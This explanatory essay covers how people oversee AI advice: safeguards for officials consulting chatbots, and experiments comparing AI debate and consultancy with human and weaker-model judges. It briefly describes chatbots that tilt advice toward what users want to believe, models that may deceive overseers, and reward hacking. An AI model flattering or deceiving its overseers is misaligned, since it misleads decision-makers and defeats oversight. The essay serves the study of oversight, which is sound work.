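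Other public bodies limit what AI may be used for. HM Inspectorate of Probation, which inspects the supervision of offenders in England and Wales, lets staff use generative AI to draft text and find information, but not as the sole or primary means of making strategic decisions or professional judgements about cases. This guards against leaving a decision to the AI, but it doesn't stop an official who has already made up her mind from asking for a persuasive justification, because that counts as drafting.

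Governments could also test whether a chatbot gives officials the answers they hope for. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) presents a theoretical model of an AI that aims both to be accurate and to make its user feel well off, and so tilts its advice towards what the user would like to believe. Even users who recognise the tilt learn less, because the AI's answers depend less on the facts.

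Egorov and Sonin show that an auditor can measure how much a chatbot's answers depend on the facts by separately varying what users say they want and what they say they believe. For example, a city could ask a chatbot about a proposed bus lane many times, as an official who wants the lane but doubts it will cut traffic, as one who opposes it but expects it to work, and as officials with the other two combinations of preference and belief. The city wouldn't need to know the right answer. Egorov and Sonin's model contains no data on real officials, but the test would cost little money to run.

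### Recording, logging and asking for the other side

Three further safeguards deal more directly with how officials use advice. None of the studies described here tested them on officials using AI, and the indirect evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

An official could record her view before consulting the AI. Every judge-advisor experiment depends on this step to measure the influence of advice. If an office's decisions almost never changed when the AI's advice differed from the recorded view, but its reports often cited the advice when it matched, a reviewer would have good reason to suspect that the office was using the AI to justify positions it already held.

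There is less reason to think that recording a view improves the decision, and doing so could anchor the official to her first answer. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger found in 1989 that people who had already committed themselves to a position thought about it in a less complex way when they had to justify it. A private note that reviewers could open later might therefore be safer than an announcement to colleagues. The official should also leave her view out of her question to the AI.

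Logging prompts would show reviewers whether an official had asked a narrow question and how many times she had asked it. The second point matters because people can select among answers. Suppose a proposal is weak, and a chatbot supports it in only 30% of its answers. If the official asks five times and the answers are independent, the chance of at least one supportive answer is:

1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83

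A colleague who sees only that answer will think the AI supports the proposal, but the log would show that it usually doesn't. A log would also have shown what the police asked Copilot. But there is no direct evidence that logging makes officials ask fairer questions, and Christensen and Moynihan's results suggest that scrutiny could make politicians argue harder for their own side. An official can also get around a log by testing questions on her own phone and then typing the most successful one at work.

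Asking for the opposing case has the best indirect support. Leung and Urminsky's participants were less swayed by slanted searches after thinking about the opposite search term. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants made choices that were closer together after a chatbot raised points on both sides. But the participants in both studies were ordinary people, and most had no public position to protect.

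In Baekgaard and colleagues' study, politicians relied more on their attitudes when they saw more evidence, so a longer list of objections might not help a politician who is already committed to a position. She might even use it to prepare her replies. The objections may do more good if they also go to the people who have to approve the decision, who could then read them in full instead of seeing only the ones she chose to answer.

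A government could test these safeguards on routine decisions such as small grants. It could randomly assign some offices to record a view before seeing the AI's advice, some to keep logs, some to request the opposing case and some to carry on as before. In every office, officials would privately rate some applications before seeing the AI's assessment. In offices not assigned to record a view first, researchers would collect these ratings for only a small sample of cases, because collecting them for every case would mean those offices were using that safeguard too.

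## People as overseers of AI systems

An official who doubts an AI's advice can usually ask someone who knows the subject better. This gets harder as AI systems come to have more knowledge than anyone available to check them. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people judge the work of such systems anyway, and most give the overseer help from an AI, often the same one she is checking. She is then like the judge in a judge-advisor experiment, except that she has to decide whether the advisor is reliable.

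Suppose a hospital asks a pharmacist to approve or reject an AI's answers about which drugs patients can safely take together. If she approves every answer because the AI usually knows more than she does, she will be right exactly as often as the AI and will never catch a mistake. If she approves only the answers that match what she already thinks, she will be right as often as she would have been without the AI. Her oversight helps only if she is right more often than the AI and more often than she would be on her own. Her errors can also spread, because developers train models on people's judgments of AI answers.

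Researchers often compare debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides before a judge, with consultancy, in which one AI argues a side the researchers assign to it. In a variant called open consultancy, the AI argues for the answer it would have given anyway, which is closer to asking an ordinary chatbot.

### Checking an AI that is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people who knew that an AI was usually but not always right. In their first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they gave a probability for each option, discussed the question with GPT-3.5, and then gave probabilities again. The researchers chose each person's questions so that GPT-3.5, when asked directly, got three of the four right.

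Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%. They would have scored 75% by accepting the model's answer every time, and the shortfall was statistically reliable. They correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the model got wrong but, judging from their overall score, wrongly answered about 100 of the 576 that it got right.

Even the count of 72 successes overstates how well people caught mistakes. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 supported the right answer during the conversation, so participants could succeed by deferring. In 40, participants got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer from what it told them. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions won't work against a model that is consistently wrong or good at deceiving people.

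Half of the participants also read an AI-written argument for each option before the conversation. These participants moved less towards the model's answer and did better on the questions it had got wrong. They scored 73% overall, compared with 69% for the others, but their improvement over their first answers was not reliably larger. The model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, which limits how much catching its mistakes could raise the overall score. The researchers hadn't planned in advance to analyse the questions it got wrong separately, so that result needs repeating.

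Participants who read the arguments ended up with less accurate probabilities. Recchia and colleagues point out that trusting an AI that is right three times out of four works well on average.

### Research that strengthened wrong answers

In the second experiment, people had more time and could check the AI's claims. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers who had done careful work on a smaller version of the task, and paid them $17.50 for each of 48 questions. For each question, participants gave a probability, read GPT-4's reasoning and answer, and gave another probability. They then searched the web for about 20 minutes and gave a final probability. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time.

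Participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before, even when the answer was wrong. This was also true of a later group who earned an extra $15 for each question they got right. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias. Participants began their research thinking that the AI was probably right, and may have become more confident whenever they found support for any of its claims. For example, an answer about a contract can define every legal term correctly but apply the wrong rule, and someone who looks up the definitions may then become more confident in the wrong answer.

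Participants were protecting a belief they had gotten from the AI a few minutes earlier. An overseer can therefore show both deference and confirmation bias, first adopting the AI's answer and then defending it as she would her own.

But the experiment doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that GPT-4 went wrong on the questions where websites were most misleading. If so, an unbiased reader would also have become more confident in the wrong answer. Ten other people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer and scored 73%, about the same as the main groups. If GPT-4's answers had badly distorted people's research, these ten should probably have done better. Their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, though, and ten people are too few to settle the matter. A larger group could show whether people become just as confident in the same wrong answers when no AI has suggested them.

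Half of the freelancers also received a list of six questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer. The list didn't improve their accuracy (73% with it and 74% without). Experts judged only about 40% of these questions likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

### An earlier, more hopeful result

Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022 that people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone, which looked like successful oversight. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on factual questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended with a right answer and 5.6 when they ended with a wrong one. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

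This pattern fits a simple strategy: answer the questions you know, and accept the model's answer to the rest. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40 out of 100 questions and guesses the other 60 from four options each, for an expected score of 55. A model gets 65% of the questions right, whether or not she knows the answer. If she keeps her own 40 answers and copies the model's for the rest, her expected score is:

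40 + 0.65 × 60 = 79

She beats both her own score and the model's without checking any claims. If a better model also knew the 40 answers she knows and still got 65% of the others right, it would score 79 alone, and she couldn't improve on that with this strategy. Recchia and colleagues therefore expect the advantage to shrink as models learn more of what people know.

People may also talk for longer about harder questions, so the length of the conversations isn't proof of this strategy. The same pattern didn't appear in the reading-comprehension part of Bowman's experiment, where people and the model together also did better than either alone. Their skills may have complemented each other there.

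Recchia and colleagues cite Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 experiments, which found that people working with an AI that outperformed them typically did worse than the AI alone.

### Debate and consultancy on COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied judgements about COVID-19, a subject on which many people already had strong views. They recruited 34 Americans with mainstream views about the disease and 34 with sceptical ones. These judges decided whether factual claims about COVID-19 were true, such as claims about how well different masks work.

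The judges gave an answer and a confidence rating, spent three rounds reading arguments and asking questions, and then answered again. In debate, one copy of GPT-4o argued that the claim was true and another that it was false. In consultancy, a single copy argued for a side the researchers had picked at random. Each format had 448 sessions, which lasted about 11 minutes on average.

Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and went from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The gap was largest among mainstream judges, who finished at 71% with debate and 56% with consultancy. Sceptical judges finished at 69% and 64%, a difference that could be due to chance. When mainstream judges were wrong both before and after the session, their confidence in the wrong answer rose by 20 points on a 100-point scale with consultancy and by 10 with debate.

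#### When the consultant agreed or disagreed

Rahman and colleagues' accuracy figures can be used to calculate how often judges changed their answers in consultancy. For example, in 140 sessions, a judge who began with the right answer was paired with a consultant who argued for the wrong one. Judges were still right at the end of 69 of these sessions (49.3%) and had given up the right answer in the other 71.

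| Judge's first answer | Consultant's side | Sessions | Judge changed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right (agrees) | 135 | 14 (10%) |
| Wrong | Wrong (agrees) | 90 | 17 (19%) |
| Wrong | Right (disagrees) | 83 | 62 (75%) |
| Right | Wrong (disagrees) | 140 | 71 (51%) |

Judges changed their answer in 133 of the 223 sessions (60%) where the consultant disagreed with them and in 31 of the 225 (14%) where it agreed. Their final answers matched the consultant's in 73% of all sessions and their own first answers in 63%.

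When a consultant disagreed with them, judges in the study by Rahman and colleagues went wrong more often by giving in than by resisting. Giving in left them with a wrong answer in 71 sessions. The paper says disagreement "frequently triggers resistance", and judges did keep their answer in 90 sessions, but they were right in 69 of those and wrong in 21. People guessing strangers' ages had also moved a long way when a simple AI recommendation contradicted a firm view, though the judges in Rahman's study heard reasons as well.

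People were more likely to switch when the consultant was right (75%) than when it was wrong (51%), so they could partly tell good arguments from bad ones.

Sceptical judges were harder to mislead. In 25 of 64 sessions (39%), they abandoned a right answer after hearing from a consultant who was wrong, compared with 46 of 76 (61%) for mainstream judges. Each judge took part in several sessions, so this difference is less certain than the totals suggest. Sceptical judges were about as willing as mainstream judges to accept correction from a consultant who was right (72% and 78%), so they don't seem to have simply refused to listen.

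#### Why judges did better with debate

The same arithmetic shows where the advantage of debate came from.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Began right, ended wrong | 43 of 283 (15%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
| Began wrong, ended right | 74 of 165 (45%) | 79 of 173 (46%) |

With debate, judges gave up right answers about half as often, but they were no more likely to correct wrong ones. Debate seems to have helped them resist bad arguments without making them more willing to abandon their own mistakes.

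One possible reason is that a judge who starts out wrong in a debate always hears a case for her own answer as well as the case against it, so she can rely on the first and dismiss the second. In consultancy she hears only one case, and when it was for the correct answer, judges who started out wrong switched 75% of the time. Researchers can't use this by showing people only arguments for correct answers, because they would have to know the answers already.

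Judges also corrected fewer of their mistakes when they began the debate more confident. They corrected 62% at low confidence, 50% at moderate confidence and 33% at high confidence. This isn't necessarily bias, because a confident person should need more convincing.

#### A fairer comparison

A consultant that argues for a random side is a weak rival for debate, because a real AI adviser would usually be right more than half the time. Judges ended up right in 84% of sessions with a right consultant and 37% of those with a wrong one. If these rates stayed the same and the consultant was right with probability p, judges' accuracy would be:

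0.84p + 0.37(1 − p)

This reaches 70%, the accuracy after debate, when p is about 0.70. When p is 0.75, it gives 72%, close to the 71% that Recchia's participants achieved with a model of that accuracy. Simple consultancy might therefore beat debate on average when the AI is more reliable. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which people did better with an oversight method than with open consultancy from a leading model.

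Average accuracy can hide the failures that oversight is meant to prevent, though. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the formula gives an accuracy of 82%, but judges still accept 63% of the AI's mistakes. A hospital might care far more about those accepted mistakes than about average accuracy.

### Newer debates

The experiments by Recchia and Rahman used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which later models have far surpassed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had the newer Claude Opus 4.5 argue before 507 non-experts. Each person judged one claim about a little-known scientific or technological subject, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of people with right and wrong general beliefs about the subjects.

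Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate. With consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance. The pattern matches Rahman's experiment, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the debate group started lower, with more room to improve, and finished not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

Combining several people's verdicts worked better. When Carro and colleagues took votes from small groups after the debates and gave more weight to confident people's votes, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate with other participants didn't help: accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. Separate votes preserve differences of opinion that a discussion might remove.

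Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that when people judged debates, their verdicts still shifted with the style of the arguments and with which side spoke first.

### When a critic helps a weak judge

Other researchers use a weaker AI as the judge, which lets them run many more debates and examine how the judge handles each argument. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. The stronger model in each pair proposed a solution, and a second copy of it served as a critic, which could agree or disagree. The weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. In three pairs, the judge was more accurate with a critic than when the proposer simply defended its solution. The critic made no difference in the other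 two.

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in the two pairs where the critic didn't help, so the experiment can't show whether one condition alone would have been enough.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a plainer account by the same researchers, describes a program that had to build a tree, a branching structure of n points. Each point has a size, which is the number of points at or below it, and the sizes had to add up to a given number, s. The top point has size n and each of the other n − 1 points has a size of at least 1, so the smallest possible total is:

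n + (n − 1) = 2n − 1

The program rejected only totals below n. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample cases and approved the program. When a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge tried n = 3 and s = 3, saw that the smallest possible total was 5, and rejected the program. In another example, a critic correctly objected that a program failed when n = 0, but the judge overruled the critic by citing a special case that wasn't in the program.

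A single critique worked as well as a longer exchange with rebuttals. Rebuttals may matter more when developers use debate to train a model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a weakened AI judge gained more from an extra round of argument than a stronger one did.

Results with AI judges may not carry over to people. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. These models probably knew many of the answers beforehand, so they had less to learn from a debate than most people did.

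### Designing for both kinds of failure

Ideally, an overseer wouldn't know which answer the AI prefers, so that she couldn't defer to it. Debate can hide the AI's preference, but not when she can guess it. For example, she already knows how an AI would answer if asked whether it is telling the truth when it claims to have good intentions. Recchia and colleagues call the resulting influence an implicit consultancy effect, and suggest that researchers test oversight methods on judges who already have a belief about which answer the AI prefers. Asking overseers to record their own answer first isn't enough to prevent deference. Participants in Recchia's and Rahman's studies did this, and many still deferred to the AI when it was wrong.

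Hiding the AI's preference from an overseer doesn't change the overseer's own preference. Collecting separate votes from people with different views is a more promising way to limit confirmation bias, because their biases may partly cancel out. This depends on finding people who disagree. Five pharmacists who trained at the same school, for example, may share a mistaken belief.

Giving the overseer a specific objection to check might guard against both failures. A critic could point out to the pharmacist that the study behind the AI's answer excluded patients with kidney disease, instead of asking her whether two drugs are safe together. She can look that up without trusting the AI, and her general opinion of the drugs shouldn't affect what she finds. The objection must be able to overturn the answer, or she may become more confident in a wrong answer as she researches it, as Recchia's freelancers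 did. The list of questions they received was a similar idea, and it may have failed because so many of the questions were poor. That would fit Elasky and colleagues' finding that a critic has to be better than the judge to be useful.

It is hard to predict how these methods would work with current models. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues in which judges agreed more with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. Carro and colleagues note that judges in the same study did better when the debaters were more persuasive. Stronger models could therefore make consultancy worse and debate better. But Khan's debaters could prove their claims by quoting from a text that the judge couldn't see, which debaters won't always be able to do.

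These experiments also haven't tested people with expert knowledge of the questions. Experts should catch more errors, but they may also rely too much on their own judgment. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment gave an AI's evidence too little weight, and the national security professionals in Logg and colleagues' study gave little weight to any advice. For people like them, confirming what they already believe may be a bigger danger than deferring to the AI, and a method that makes overseers more suspicious of the AI could make them less accurate.

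A good test would have experts judge a current model's work in their own field, on questions that other specialists had already settled. Some would work alone, some would see the answer the model had chosen and its reasons, and others would see a debate or a single critique. Researchers would report accuracy separately for each of four cases, depending on whether the expert was right at the start and whether the AI was right. Experts who defer to the AI would do badly whenever it was wrong, while those who only confirm their own views would do badly whenever they had started out wrong.
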